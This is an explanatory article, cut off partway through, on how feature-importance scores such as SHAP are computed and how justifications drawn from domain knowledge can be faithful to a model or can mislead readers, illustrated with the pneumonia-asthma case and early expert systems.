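# Explaining feature importance with outside domain knowledge, and how it can mislead users

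## What a feature importance score says

A predictive model uses known facts about a case to estimate something not yet known, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or a patient will survive an illness. Each input, such as the length of the loan or the patient's age, is called a feature. Models often combine many features in ways too complex for a person to follow, so researchers have developed methods that measure how much each feature contributed to the output. These methods produce numbers, but a doctor or a loan applicant usually also wants to know why a feature should bear on the outcome. That reason has to come from outside the model, from a textbook, a scientific paper, an expert or a language model. Explaining feature importance with domain knowledge means finding such reasons and attaching them to predictions. Good reasons help readers judge whether to believe a prediction,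 but a bad reason can make an error look medically sound.

The phrase "feature importance" covers two quantities that people easily confuse. Importance in the strict sense measures how much a feature moves the model's predictions across all cases, regardless of direction. A feature's effect is how far and in which direction it moves a single prediction, such as how much a patient's age raised or lowered that patient's score. The number that records this effect is called a feature attribution.

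Medical papers tend to report the first quantity. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a 2026 systematic review of models for sepsis in intensive care, found 64 studies that reported an explanation method, and they usually ranked features across all patients instead of explaining individual cases. The most common method among them was SHAP, which computes attributions for single predictions and can average them into a ranking. SHAP is widely used elsewhere in medicine too. *The application of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in electronic health record research*, a 2024 scoping review, counted it in 63 of 76 publications.

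### How SHAP shares out a prediction

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) based SHAP on the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for one case and its average output.

The calculation starts from the average output, which is the best guess for a patient about whom nothing is known. It then reveals the patient's features one at a time and credits each feature with the resulting change in the expected output. That credit can depend on the order. Suppose a model returns 1 for patients who are both over 70 and feverish and 0 for everyone else, and each trait occurs independently in half of all patients. The average output is 0.25. For a patient with both traits, revealing the first raises the expected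 output to 0.5, a gain of 0.25, and revealing the second raises it to 1, a gain of 0.5. SHAP averages each feature's gain over every possible order, so each trait gets 0.375.

In symbols, the SHAP value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of features and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The term v(S) stands for the model's expected output when one knows only the features in S. The second bracket is therefore the movement that follows when feature i joins the features in S. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly those features come before i. With three features, the weights are one third for the empty set, one sixth for each of the other features alone, and one third for both together.

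Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only way to divide the credit that meets three conditions. The attributions and the starting value must add up to the model's output. A feature missing from the case must get no credit. And if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its attribution must not fall. Computing the attributions exactly can be slow, because the number of sets doubles with each added feature. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) introduced a much faster exact method for models built from decision trees, which are common in medicine and finance.

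For a linear model the formula collapses. Such a model multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results, so if the features are independent of one another, revealing one of them moves the expectation by the same amount in every order. The SHAP value is then

φᵢ = βᵢ (xᵢ − μᵢ)

that is, the coefficient times the difference between the patient's value and the average value.

### A patient with pneumonia

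This example uses a linear model that predicts whether a patient with pneumonia will die. Its numbers are illustrative, but its unexpected negative coefficient for asthma has a counterpart in a real study. The model's output is in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of death to the chance of survival, because the features' contributions add up on that scale. Its average output is −2.0, which corresponds to a risk of 11.9%. The patient is 75 and has asthma and a high blood urea level.

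| Feature | This patient | Average | Coefficient | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 75 | 60 | 0.04 per year | +0.60 |
| High blood urea | yes (1) | 0.20 | 0.50 | +0.40 |
| Asthma | yes (1) | 0.10 | −0.70 | −0.63 |

The averages for urea and asthma are the shares of patients who have them, 20% and 10%. Adding the three SHAP values to the starting point gives −2.0 + 0.60 + 0.40 − 0.63 = −1.63, or a risk of about 16.4%.

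In the asthma row, the coefficient is −0.70 but the attribution is −0.63, because SHAP compares the patient with an average that includes some people with asthma. For the same reason, a patient without asthma gets an attribution of +0.07 for not having it. An otherwise identical patient without asthma would have log-odds of −0.93, a risk of 28.3%. In the model, asthma goes with a much better chance of survival.

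The example also shows that a feature with low overall importance can have a large effect on one patient's prediction. Importance is usually measured as the average size of a feature's SHAP values over all patients, ignoring sign. For asthma this is about 0.13, since one patient in ten gets 0.63 and the other nine get 0.07. For urea it is 0.16, and for age it is 0.48 if patients' ages lie 12 years from the mean on average. Asthma ranks last of the three overall but has the largest effect for this patient, which a doctor who sees only the overall ranking would not learn. *Explainable AI for Trees* describes the same pattern in real mortality data, where many medical test values had little importance overall but greatly changed the predicted risk of a few people.

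### Correlated features and proxies

The simple formula assumes independent features, and hospital data seldom oblige. Older patients tend to have more urea in their blood, so learning a patient's age already shifts what one expects of the urea reading. Anyone who computes v(S) must then decide how to fill in the features that are not in S. The "interventional" version fills them in from the general run of patients and ignores the correlation. The "observational" version fills them in with values that tend to accompany the known ones. (The first name can mislead: the intervention is on the inputs to the model, and nobody intervenes on a patient.)

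Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* how the choice affects the scores. They took a linear model with coefficients 1, 2 and 3 and a case in which every feature is one unit above its average of zero. When the features are independent, both versions give scores of 1, 2 and 3. When the second and third features correlate, the observational version begins to split their credit, and each of their scores approaches 2.5 as the correlation approaches 1, even though the model is the same.

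They then trained a model of five-year mortality on survey data from 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size but not body mass index. The interventional version gave body mass index a score of zero. The observational version gave it a nonzero score because it correlates with features that the model did use.

Chen and colleagues conclude that neither version is right in general. Someone turned down by a bank needs attributions that are true to the bank's model, whereas a biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response may prefer attributions that are true to the data and spread credit over related genes. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that "the Shapley value" of a feature is underdetermined unless the researcher states which version was used. The interventional version seems the better default for describing what a model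 did, since it gives no credit to a feature that the model ignores. However, it runs the model on combinations of values that no real patient could have.

Correlation also lets a feature act as a proxy for something else. High blood urea often reflects failing kidneys or dehydration, so a model with no direct measure of either can pick up part of the danger from the urea reading. *Machine learning algorithms for predicting glycemic control and weight loss outcomes*, a 2026 study of patients taking GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and weight loss, warns that an influential predictor in its SHAP results may be a marker of severe disease or complex treatment without directly affecting how the patient responds. Chen and colleagues point out that a linear model may still depend on a sensitive trait through proxies after a developer has removed the trait from the inputs.

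### Why an attribution is not a causal effect

Sarpong and Commey list three causal claims that have appeared in published applied papers and that no standard attribution method supports without strong further assumptions. The claims are that a feature caused the prediction, that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution, and that one feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon. The second is false in the pneumonia example, where the patient's age has an attribution of 0.60 but one more year would add 0.04.

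The first claim is easier to defend than the other two, at least if it concerns only the model. Changing an input that the model uses will usually change its output. Chen and colleagues tested this on a model of loan defaults by setting each applicant's features to their averages in the order of their SHAP values. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they used interventional SHAP values to set the order than when they used observational ones. But an applicant could lower their predicted risk this way without becoming more likely to repay.

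Simulated data shows most clearly how far a feature's role in prediction can differ from its real effect, because the true causes are known. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription business and trained a model to predict who would renew. The SHAP values linked reporting more bugs to a higher predicted chance of renewal, and bigger discounts to a lower one. Both patterns help the model predict renewal, but neither is a causal effect. In the simulation, reporting a bug had no effect on renewal and encountering one slightly lowered it, but the customers who most needed the product both reported more bugs and renewed more often. Discounts slightly increased renewal, but they looked harmful because the sales staff gave the largest ones to the customers they expected to lose.

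Advertising is the more worrying case. Spending on it had no effect on renewal, yet it received a positive attribution because it was a proxy for two things that did, how much a customer used the product and how recently it had been upgraded. A manager will question a report that links bug reports to loyalty, but will probably respond to one that links advertising to loyalty by buying more advertising. Dillon and colleagues could correct this error with a causal method that adjusts for usage and upgrades, since the data contained both. The data did not include the need for the product, and deciding whether such a hidden cause exists takes knowledge of the business.

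A feature can receive an attribution even if it has no connection to the outcome. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. In their simplified equation, the reading is 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrates eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. Breakfast and diabetes are independent. If the reading is 125 and the patient ate 100 units of carbohydrate, breakfast accounts for the 40 points above 85. If the patient ate nothing, diabetes becomes the likely explanation. For the same reading, a large breakfast therefore lowers the estimated chance of diabetes, and its Shapley value is negative, as it would be if breakfast protected against the disease. The data alone cannot show whether breakfast is protective or unrelated to diabetes. Martin and Haufe propose a modified Shapley value that gives breakfast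 no importance, but computing it requires the user to first supply a diagram of what causes what.

Lay readers quite easily mistake an explanation of a score for advice on how to change it. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) reports interviews with nine people who had no training in machine learning and were shown a SHAP chart for an application to raise a credit card limit. All nine correctly read which features counted most and whether each had helped or hurt. Four also took the chart as evidence of how the score would move if a feature changed, and three used it to work out what the applicant should do. One reasoned that three features with negative contributions needed to change because "their values were low and we need to increase them", but the values might as easily have been too high. Nine interviews cannot show how common this mistake is, but it is a natural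 one to make, because the chart shows whether each feature raised or lowered the score and not how the score would respond to a change in that feature.

Similarly, a clinician looking at the pneumonia prediction cannot tell from the figure of −0.63 whether asthma somehow protected the lungs or doctors simply treated patients with asthma sooner. In the second case, sending such a patient home as low-risk would take away the treatment that made the risk low. Developers increasingly use language models to put such figures into words because, as *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) observes, applicants cannot be expected to know what a SHAP value of +0.135 means. "Asthma lowered the predicted risk" is easier to read than −0.63 but contains no more information. The clinician will still want to know why asthma would matter, and the model's coefficients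 and averages do not explain that.

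## Describing the model or justifying its claim

A clinician who asks why asthma lowered the predicted risk of dying from pneumonia may want to know which inputs moved the estimate and by how much. An answer to that question is a model description. The clinician may instead want to know why someone with asthma would be less likely to die of pneumonia. An answer to that is a domain justification, which uses knowledge from outside the model to explain why a feature should bear on the outcome. Anyone who builds an explanation has to choose between the two early, because they need different materials and fail in different ways. A description fails when it misstates the model's computation, while a justification fails when it is wrong about the world. A justification can also be right about the world and have nothing to do with the computation.

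### The parts of an argument

In 1958 the philosopher Stephen Toulmin published a scheme for analysing arguments that makes it easier to see the difference between describing a model and justifying its claim. Shankar, Tu and Musen used it in *Medical Arguments in an Automated Health Care System* to organise the explanations of a program that advises doctors on high blood pressure. The scheme has six parts. The claim is the conclusion, and the data are the particular facts it rests on. The warrant is the general statement that justifies the step from the data to the claim, and the backing is the evidence for the warrant. The qualifier is how strongly the claim holds, and the rebuttal is the set of circumstances in which it would fail.

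In the blood pressure program, the data might be that a patient has isolated systolic hypertension, meaning that only the upper of the two readings is high. The claim is that the doctor should add a thiazide diuretic. The warrant is that this condition is a compelling reason to use that drug, and the backing is a national guideline and the trial literature.

The pneumonia example from the previous section fits the same scheme.

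| Part | In the pneumonia example |
|---|---|
| Data | The patient has pneumonia and a history of asthma |
| Claim | The patient is less likely to die than a similar patient without asthma |
| Warrant | Hospitals give pneumonia patients with asthma faster and more intensive care, and that care saves lives |
| Backing | Admission records, and evidence on the effects of intensive care |
| Qualifier | Usually |
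| Rebuttal | Unless a doctor sends the patient home, or the hospital stops treating asthma as urgent |

Nothing in the table refers to the model. The model reached its estimate by adding −0.70 to the score, as it does for anyone with asthma. A neural network or an experienced nurse could have reached the same claim in a different way, and the warrant would support it just as well. Nobody could infer the warrant from the model either, because the coefficient would be −0.70 whatever the reason for the lower death rate.

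*TRACE* (2026), a proposal for making the reasoning of AI agents auditable, observes that in most real arguments only the claim and the data are visible. A chart of SHAP values adds the weight of each feature, but it also leaves out the warrant, the reason the data support the claim, so readers supply their own.

One possible warrant that does concern the model is that its estimates have matched the death rates of similar patients in the past. The backing would be a test on patients held out of the training data. People trust many instruments on such grounds without knowing how they work. But the patients in the test received the hospital's usual care, so a good result is not evidence of what would happen to an asthmatic patient sent home. Someone has to know why asthmatic patients survive to recognize that exception.

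### From rule traces to recorded principles

Researchers faced this problem decades ago in expert systems, programs that apply rules gathered from human specialists. MYCIN, a 1970s program that recommended antibiotics, let users type WHY when it prompted them for a fact and HOW when it gave them a conclusion. According to *Explaining reasoning* (Southwick, 1991), the program kept a record of the rules it applied. WHY traced this record up towards the current goal, and HOW traced it down through the rules behind the conclusion. The answers accurately described the model because they cited the rules that had produced the advice.

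However, MYCIN's rules did not include the reasons behind them, a problem Southwick sums up as "shallow rules give shallow explanations". One rule was not to prescribe tetracycline to a child under seven, and a trace would show only the child's age. The reason for the rule is that tetracycline discolours young children's teeth. A doctor who knows this can judge whether an infection is grave enough to justify the staining. William Clancey, who tried to use the rules for teaching, found that they did not explain to students why a conclusion followed from its premises.

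In *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, Wallis and Shortliffe give another example from MYCIN. For one dangerous bloodstream infection, the program recommended carbenicillin and a second antibiotic. Its rule selected the right drugs but did not mention that the two work better in combination. Wallis and Shortliffe built a prototype that reasoned over a network of causes and effects. It could explain, for example, that overactive parathyroid glands lead to kidney stones by breaking down bone, which raises calcium levels in the blood and urine. Where they chose not to encode a mechanism in detail, they attached a short explanatory text to the rule. On the screen, this text might look much like an explanation drawn from the network, though the program had not used it in its reasoning.

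In William Swartout's more radical approach, a program called XPLAIN wrote the expert system. The developer supplied facts and causal relations about the field, and general principles for performing tasks in it. Each principle consisted of a goal, a method for reaching it and a rationale that tied the method to the facts. A component called the Writer broke the overall goal into smaller ones until it had a working program, and recorded every step. Swartout applied the approach to dosing digitalis, a heart drug. XPLAIN could then answer a question about a step in the program by tracing it back to the principle and the medical facts from which the Writer had derived it.

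The Explainable Expert Systems project at the University of Southern California developed the idea further. Paris writes in *Explainable Expert Systems* that the builder of a conventional system combines facts and methods into rules in his or her head, and nobody records the process. The project's demonstration program advised programmers on improving Lisp code, for example by replacing the command "setq" with "setf". A conventional system would have contained only that rule. This one derived it from the general principle that one improves a quality of a program by applying changes that improve that quality, and from the fact that setf has more general uses and so makes a program easier to maintain. Paris concedes that some programmers will disagree about setf, and argues that seeing the rationale matters most in such cases. The rationale lets a programmer say what is wrong with the rule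 instead of just ignoring it.

In both projects a justification was also a faithful description, because the principle that justified a step had also produced that step. The blood pressure program came close to this, because the warrant for a drug was part of what Shankar and colleagues call "reasoning information", which includes the patient's data and the guideline's rules. They distinguish this from "supporting information", such as trial reports, which the program showed to doctors but did not compute with.

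The developer of a learned model has no such record. Training would set asthma's coefficient to −0.70 because that value fitted the data on past deaths, without using any principle about asthma. Anyone who wants a medical reason for the number has to find one afterwards.

### Reasons built after the fact

Some designers of expert systems chose to explain results with outside domain knowledge even though they had the system's rules. In *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, Wick and Thompson (1992) argued that a trace of the system's reasoning suits the engineers who maintain it better than the people who use it. They argued that a good explanation often has to reorganise the reasoning substantially and add information to support the result. They therefore treated explanation as a separate problem, to be solved with additional knowledge of the field.

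Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, calls the two resulting sequences the line of reasoning and the line of explanation. The explaining process looks for plausible connections between the steps it can observe in the program's reasoning. Wick compares this to how human experts explain their work, since they seldom remember every step of their own thinking and fill the gaps with textbook knowledge. If the program's method is too complicated for a user, the explanation can substitute a simpler one.

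That substitution may help a user follow the case for a conclusion, but it hides any mistake in the method the program actually used. Wick also saw how the separation could expose mistakes. Some expert systems contain rules learned from experience, and trying to justify such a rule might reveal exceptions that the learning process missed. This works only if the attempt can fail, because a process that always finds some plausible connection gives no warning of a mistake.

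In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) had twenty practising auditors evaluate the output of a simulated auditing expert system that offered traces, justifications and strategies as explanations. Southwick illustrates similar types with a program that diagnoses a clogged fuel filter when an engine won't run. A trace gives the driver's report of spluttering and the rule that connects spluttering with the filter. A strategic explanation is that the program checked the fuel system first because the symptoms suggested a fault there. A justification, which Southwick calls a deep explanation, is that a clogged filter keeps petrol from reaching the carburettor. Ye and Johnson found that explanations could make the system's advice more acceptable to the auditors, and that justifications changed their attitudes most.

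Ye and Johnson's finding concerns whether auditors believed the system's conclusions. It does not separate sound advice from faulty advice, so it cannot show whether justifications helped the auditors tell the two apart. Ye and Johnson expect the result to hold in other fields where decisions are consequential and hard to verify, but those are also the fields where a rise in acceptance is hardest to interpret.

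Suppose a system gives 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right, and users accept 60% of them regardless of quality. They follow 48 right recommendations and 12 wrong ones. If added justifications raise acceptance to 80%, again regardless of quality, users follow 64 right recommendations and 16 wrong ones. Both acceptance and the number of errors that users adopt have risen by a third. Users make better decisions overall, but only because the system is usually right. If it were right in only 20 cases out of 100, the same justifications would make their decisions worse. Ideally, users would show appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Measuring this requires an experiment in which the correct answers are known and some of the advice is wrong.

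Researchers on expert systems wrote openly about using explanations to persuade. Wallis and Shortliffe list persuasion among the functions of a good explanation, which may persuade users that unexpected advice is appropriate. Gregor and Benbasat, in *Explanations from intelligent systems*, concluded from a review of the research that explanations built on Toulmin's model should be more persuasive and lead to more trust and acceptance. Southwick was more wary, writing that an explanation can make users happy with a conclusion without giving them what they would need to refute it. He proposes judging explanations by whether users can act on a conclusion or refute it. By that standard, an explanation that gives a warrant without its rebuttal is incomplete. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, also warns that justification can turn into persuasion.

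### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the real case behind the asthma coefficient. In the mid-1990s, researchers at several institutions trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, they had a 0.86 chance of ranking a randomly chosen patient who died at higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features, as the model in the pneumonia example does.

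The project also tried a program that learned readable rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The researchers asked the project's doctors, who considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk about the case. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help sooner. Hospitals then treat them as urgent cases and often send them straight to intensive care. This worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana and colleagues write that these patients' risk would have been much higher without hospital care.

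The prediction was therefore accurate for the patients in the data but dangerous to use for deciding whom to send home.

The team could have repaired the neural networks, for instance by removing asthma from the inputs, but decided against using them because nobody could tell what else they had learned. If pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment, the networks may have learned to associate pregnancy with lower risk. The team used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could see the weight and change it by hand.

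Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on data from 14,199 of these patients, about 11% of whom had died. The model adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus terms for a few pairs of features, and a doctor can inspect every one. It scored slightly higher than logistic regression (0.857 against 0.843) and found the asthma pattern again. It also linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to lower risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier and more aggressive care explains these patterns too, but they recommend investigating further before anyone edits the model.

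An alternative to the doctors' explanation, invented here, is that asthma keeps immune cells in the airways primed, so they attack invading bacteria sooner. This sounds like textbook biology and fits a negative coefficient exactly as well as the doctors' explanation does. But only the biological protection would continue if the patient were sent home. The model's other inputs would not help much in deciding between the two explanations, since none of the 46 features recorded what treatment a patient went on to receive.

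The doctors' account is itself a domain justification, because its authority comes from their knowledge of how hospitals handled such patients. Only the pattern that prompted the question came from the model.

The same paper contains a small example of how easy it is to find a biological reason for a pattern in a model. In the newer model, the predicted risk of death drops after age 100. Caruana and colleagues think the drop is probably not real, because the data contain very few patients of that age and the model may have fitted chance variation. But they add in a footnote that people who live so long may belong to a rare group with genetic traits that help them survive. A reader who saw only the footnote might well accept the genetic explanation for a drop that probably results from sparse data.

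### Whether a reason is true and whether the model used it

An explanation is faithful if it agrees with what the model did, and plausible if it convinces a reader, whether or not it is true or faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language-processing models, Jacovi and Goldberg urge researchers to distinguish clearly between the qualities they want from an explanation. They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since an all-or-nothing standard may be unrealistic.

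The pneumonia patient shows why it is useful to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Suppose an explanation includes only that the patient's age and high blood urea raised the risk. Both statements are faithful to the model. But those two features alone would raise the log-odds from the starting value of −2.0 to −1.0, which is a risk of 26.9%. The model's estimate was 16.4%. The explanation is less faithful than one that also includes asthma, but more faithful than one that gets the direction of a feature's effect wrong.

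Faithfulness needs a further definition for domain justifications, because a model of this kind contains coefficients but no mechanisms. In the table below, the model "used" a reason if it relied on the feature named in the reason and that feature shifted the prediction in the direction the reason implies. All the examples concern the 75-year-old patient with asthma.

| Reason offered | True of patients? | Used by the model? | What a reader may wrongly conclude |
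|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is lower because hospitals treat pneumonia patients with asthma sooner and more intensively | Yes | Yes | The model has taken this patient's treatment into account, so its estimate will hold at home |
| Risk is lower because asthma keeps immune cells on alert in the airways | No | Yes | Asthma protects this patient with or without hospital care |
| Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous because it narrows the airways | Yes | No, it counted asthma in the opposite direction | The model has already added risk for the asthma |
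| Risk is lower because earlier colds have made the patient immune to pneumonia | No | No, it has no data on colds | The patient has this protection and the model detected it |

Even the reason that passes both tests can mislead. It correctly explains why asthmatic patients survive, and the model did lower its risk estimate for them, but the model has no information about intensive care and cannot adjust that estimate when the care changes.

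The statement about narrowed airways is probably the most troublesome for anyone who checks explanations by looking up the medicine. It agrees with doctors' view of asthma as a serious risk factor, and a search for "asthma" and "pneumonia" could easily turn it up along with a respectable source. Placed next to the prediction, it would hide what a clinician most needs to know, that asthma lowers the model's predicted risk. The invented immune mechanism is less medically sound, but it at least shows the direction of the effect and may prompt a doctor to object.

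Different people can also catch different errors. A lung specialist can reject the immune mechanism without access to the model, and a developer can see that the model has no data on colds without knowing any medicine. Neither check can replace the other. A reason is supported when an identifiable source says what the explanation claims. It lacks support if it has no source, even if it is true, or if its source doesn't contain it. A domain justification is ungrounded if it lacks support or faithfulness.

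### Which question the reader is asking

Those who put justification first start from the decision the reader has to make. In *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions* (2017), Biran and McKeown argue that predictions are of limited use to people who cannot justify their trust in them. Even a perfectly accurate report that the model adds −0.70 for asthma gives little help to a doctor deciding about a patient, because the doctor can neither check the number against medical knowledge nor tell when it would stop applying.

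*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of clinicians who worked with an AI system that recommends treatments, gives this view some support. The clinicians who found the system most useful treated its output as evidence to weigh alongside their own assessment. Someone who uses a prediction this way will want to know what other evidence supports or contradicts it, which they can find in medical literature but not in a list of coefficients.

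Shankar and colleagues surveyed 58 primary care professionals about what they wanted from the blood pressure program. Most wanted, at a minimum, to see the rules that had produced the recommendation. Nearly half wanted the explanation to include the relevant parts of the guideline, and a third preferred to have the rules, the guideline and references to the literature. The survey suggests that doctors would not be satisfied with references alone. It does not show that they would want the coefficients of a learned model, because the program's rules were readable medical statements.

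The argument for putting faithfulness first is that an explanation cannot reveal a model's mistake if it would read the same whatever the model had done. The pneumonia project discovered the asthma rule because one program displayed what it had learned. If the researchers had only asked for medical reasons why particular patients were at low risk, they might have received good ones and noticed nothing. This is why it matters in practice to assess faithfulness separately, as Jacovi and Goldberg recommend.

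The asthma case also shows that a reason can be found for either sign of a coefficient. Narrowed airways would have explained a positive coefficient, just as prompt treatment explained the negative one. How much a reason should raise confidence in a prediction depends on how often the search would have found one for a wrong prediction. Suppose that 80% of a model's predictions are right, so the odds are 4 to 1. If a search finds a convincing reason for 95% of the right predictions and 90% of the wrong ones, finding one multiplies the odds by 95/90, and the chance that the prediction is right rises only to about 81%. If a stricter search finds reasons for 90% of the right predictions and 30% of the wrong ones, finding one triples the odds, and the chance rises to about 92%. A search that often finds no reason for wrong predictions therefore provides better evidence about the claim.

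Much of the disagreement disappears when an explanation describes the model in one sentence and justifies its claim in another. "The model lowered the risk because asthmatic patients receive intensive care" is false, since the model has no information about intensive care. "The model lowered the risk for asthma. Doctors attribute these patients' better survival to intensive care" is true, and the clinician can see whom to question about each part. If there is room for only one part, the choice should depend on the reader.

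A developer looking for faults first needs a description of the patterns the model has learned. Medical knowledge then helps to pick out the suspicious ones, and the developer can look for their causes before deciding what to repair. If every pattern comes with a justification, the suspicious ones look normal and are harder to notice.

A clinician needs the justification, including its rebuttal, but also enough description to know whether the model counted each feature as raising or lowering risk. How the prediction will be used also matters. In lecture slides, Caruana (2022) describes the unrepaired pneumonia model as good for health insurers but needing repair before doctors use it to make treatment decisions. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under the usual care, and the lower risk the model predicts for patients with asthma is correct for that purpose.

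A rejected loan applicant is asking mainly about the model. The claim that longer loans default more often, even if true and well documented, does not tell the applicant whether loan length counted in this decision or whether the lender had the right figure for it. Chen and colleagues argued that the applicant needs attributions that are true to the bank's own model. The general claim becomes useful once a description of the model has shown that loan length did count and the applicant wants to argue that it should not have.

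## Finding reasons in text and scientific literature

A learned model doesn't record why a feature affects the outcome, so developers who want to give reasons usually look for them in existing text. An encyclopedia can define a feature, and a medical journal can report what happened to patients who had it. The software has to pick the features that need a reason, search for text about them, choose among the results and write an explanation. Any of these steps can go wrong even if every sentence in the explanation is true. For example, a correct definition of asthma may not explain why asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk.

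### Sorting features by role

Biran and McKeown's *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions* covers the whole process for a linear model, from the coefficients to a finished paragraph. The method starts with two quantities for each feature:

effect of feature i = θᵢ xᵢ

importance of feature i = θᵢ x̄ᵢ

Here θᵢ is the feature's coefficient for the predicted class (such as "survives"), xᵢ is its value in this case, and x̄ᵢ is its average value among training cases of that class. Importance is the expected effect in a typical case of that class. Unlike the importance scores described earlier, it can be positive or negative. The effect differs from a SHAP value because it does not subtract the average.

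The method labels each importance "high positive", "low" or "high negative", handling positive and negative importances separately. Within each group, it selects features from the largest importance down until they make up more than 75% of the group's total. The cut-off for "high" is halfway between the smallest importance selected and the largest left out. For example, if four features had importances of 5, 3, 1 and 1, the first two would make up 80% of the total and the cut-off would be 2. The method then uses the same cut-off to label the effects. Each feature's importance and effect labels together determine its role.

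| | Effect: high positive | Effect: low | Effect: high negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Importance: high positive** | Normal evidence | Missing evidence | Contrarian counter-evidence |
| **Importance: low** | Exceptional evidence | Negligible | Exceptional counter-evidence |
| **Importance: high negative** | Contrarian evidence | Missing counter-evidence | Normal counter-evidence |

Normal evidence is a feature that usually supports such a prediction, and exceptional evidence is a feature that seldom matters but does here. Contrarian evidence supports the prediction although the feature usually counts against it. Missing evidence is an important feature that contributed little this time. Biran and McKeown believed they were the first to include missing evidence in explanations, though people often consider it when making decisions. The method mentions all features except negligible ones.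 It leaves readers to judge whether exceptional evidence is a warning sign or a rare but solid cause.

The pneumonia patient's estimated risk of death is 16.4%, so a classifier that picks the more likely outcome predicts survival. Features that raised the estimated risk count against this prediction, and asthma counts in its favour. Suppose age enters the model as years above 50, and survivors have the same averages as all patients.

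| Feature | Importance | Effect | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | +0.07 (high) | +0.70 (high) | Normal evidence |
| Age, in years above 50 | −0.40 (high) | −1.00 (high) | Normal counter-evidence |
| High blood urea | −0.10 (low) | −0.50 (high) | Exceptional counter-evidence |

On the negative side, age makes up 80% of the total importance, so the cut-off is halfway between 0.40 and 0.10, at 0.25. Urea's importance is below the cut-off, but its effect is above it. For a patient of 52, age would have an effect of only −0.08, so it would count as missing counter-evidence. For a patient of 40, the effect would be +0.40, so age would count as contrarian evidence.

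Asthma gets high importance only because no other feature in this small model favours survival. Patients without asthma, including nine out of ten survivors, would therefore have "missing evidence". A model with more features would be less likely to produce such an odd result, but the method has no check to catch it.

The roles also depend on where a feature's scale starts. If the developer enters age in years since birth and adjusts the model's constant term to match, every prediction stays the same. But the importance of age changes to −2.40 and the cut-off rises to 1.25, so urea becomes negligible and disappears from the explanation. SHAP values would not change, because they measure each feature from its average. Biran and McKeown acknowledge a related weakness, which is that when several correlated features share the credit for one piece of evidence, each may look too weak to mention.

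### From roles to sentences

The software uses a template to turn each role into a sentence, such as "[feature] exhibits typical evidence in support of the prediction". Each role has five templates that paraphrase one another. The resulting sentences are the core messages, which describe the model. Secondary messages add domain knowledge and are meant to explain why a feature might matter in the real world.

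The secondary messages come from Wikipedia. A program scans it once for each model and keeps sentences in which a feature's name is the subject. It discards long sentences and those with more than one other proper noun, because they tend to depend on their context. The remaining sentences are mostly definitions, and the program finds none for many features. Biran and McKeown tested the method on a model of share prices, where "return on equity" is a standard term that an encyclopedia would define, but "neutral 5day returns" is not. The filter does not check which meaning of a word is intended, so a developer who shortened "5 day momentum" to "momentum" might get a definition from physics.

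For each prediction, the software then selects from the stored sentences, favouring those that mention the same things as the core messages and groups of sentences that share a theme. It measures overlap with the Jaccard coefficient, the number of items two sets have in common divided by the number of distinct items across both. A core message about asthma and a sentence about asthma and airways would score one half. The software penalises each added sentence, so it selects few.

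This procedure keeps a paragraph on its subject, but it ignores the outcome and the sign of the feature's effect. For the pneumonia patient, a definition of asthma as a long-term inflammation of the airways would easily pass, even though it would follow a statement that asthma is typical evidence for survival. A reader might well conclude that inflamed airways make pneumonia more dangerous, which is the opposite of what the model computed.

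The software then orders the sentences, putting the prediction first and arranging the rest with a statistical model of how sentences follow one another. It may join two pieces of evidence with "in addition" or put a contrasting phrase between evidence and counter-evidence. Half the time it uses no connecting phrase, and each time it uses one, it halves the chance of using that phrase again. The ordering and connecting phrases make the paragraph read more smoothly, but the phrases do not show how a definition relates to an outcome.

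### The stock market experiment

Biran and McKeown tested the method on predictions of whether a share price would rise or fall over ten business days. Their classifier used 23 features, such as recent returns and the price-to-earnings ratio. They took its 7 July 2016 predictions for 487 large American companies, hid the companies' names, and asked 33 crowd workers with no special knowledge of investing whether to buy or avoid each stock. The two workers who made the most virtual money would earn a bonus.

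Workers saw the prediction either alone or with a graphic of the main features' effects, the generated text, or both. They answered 1,948 questions, one for each stock in each condition. An answer was correct if the worker bought a stock that rose or avoided one that fell.

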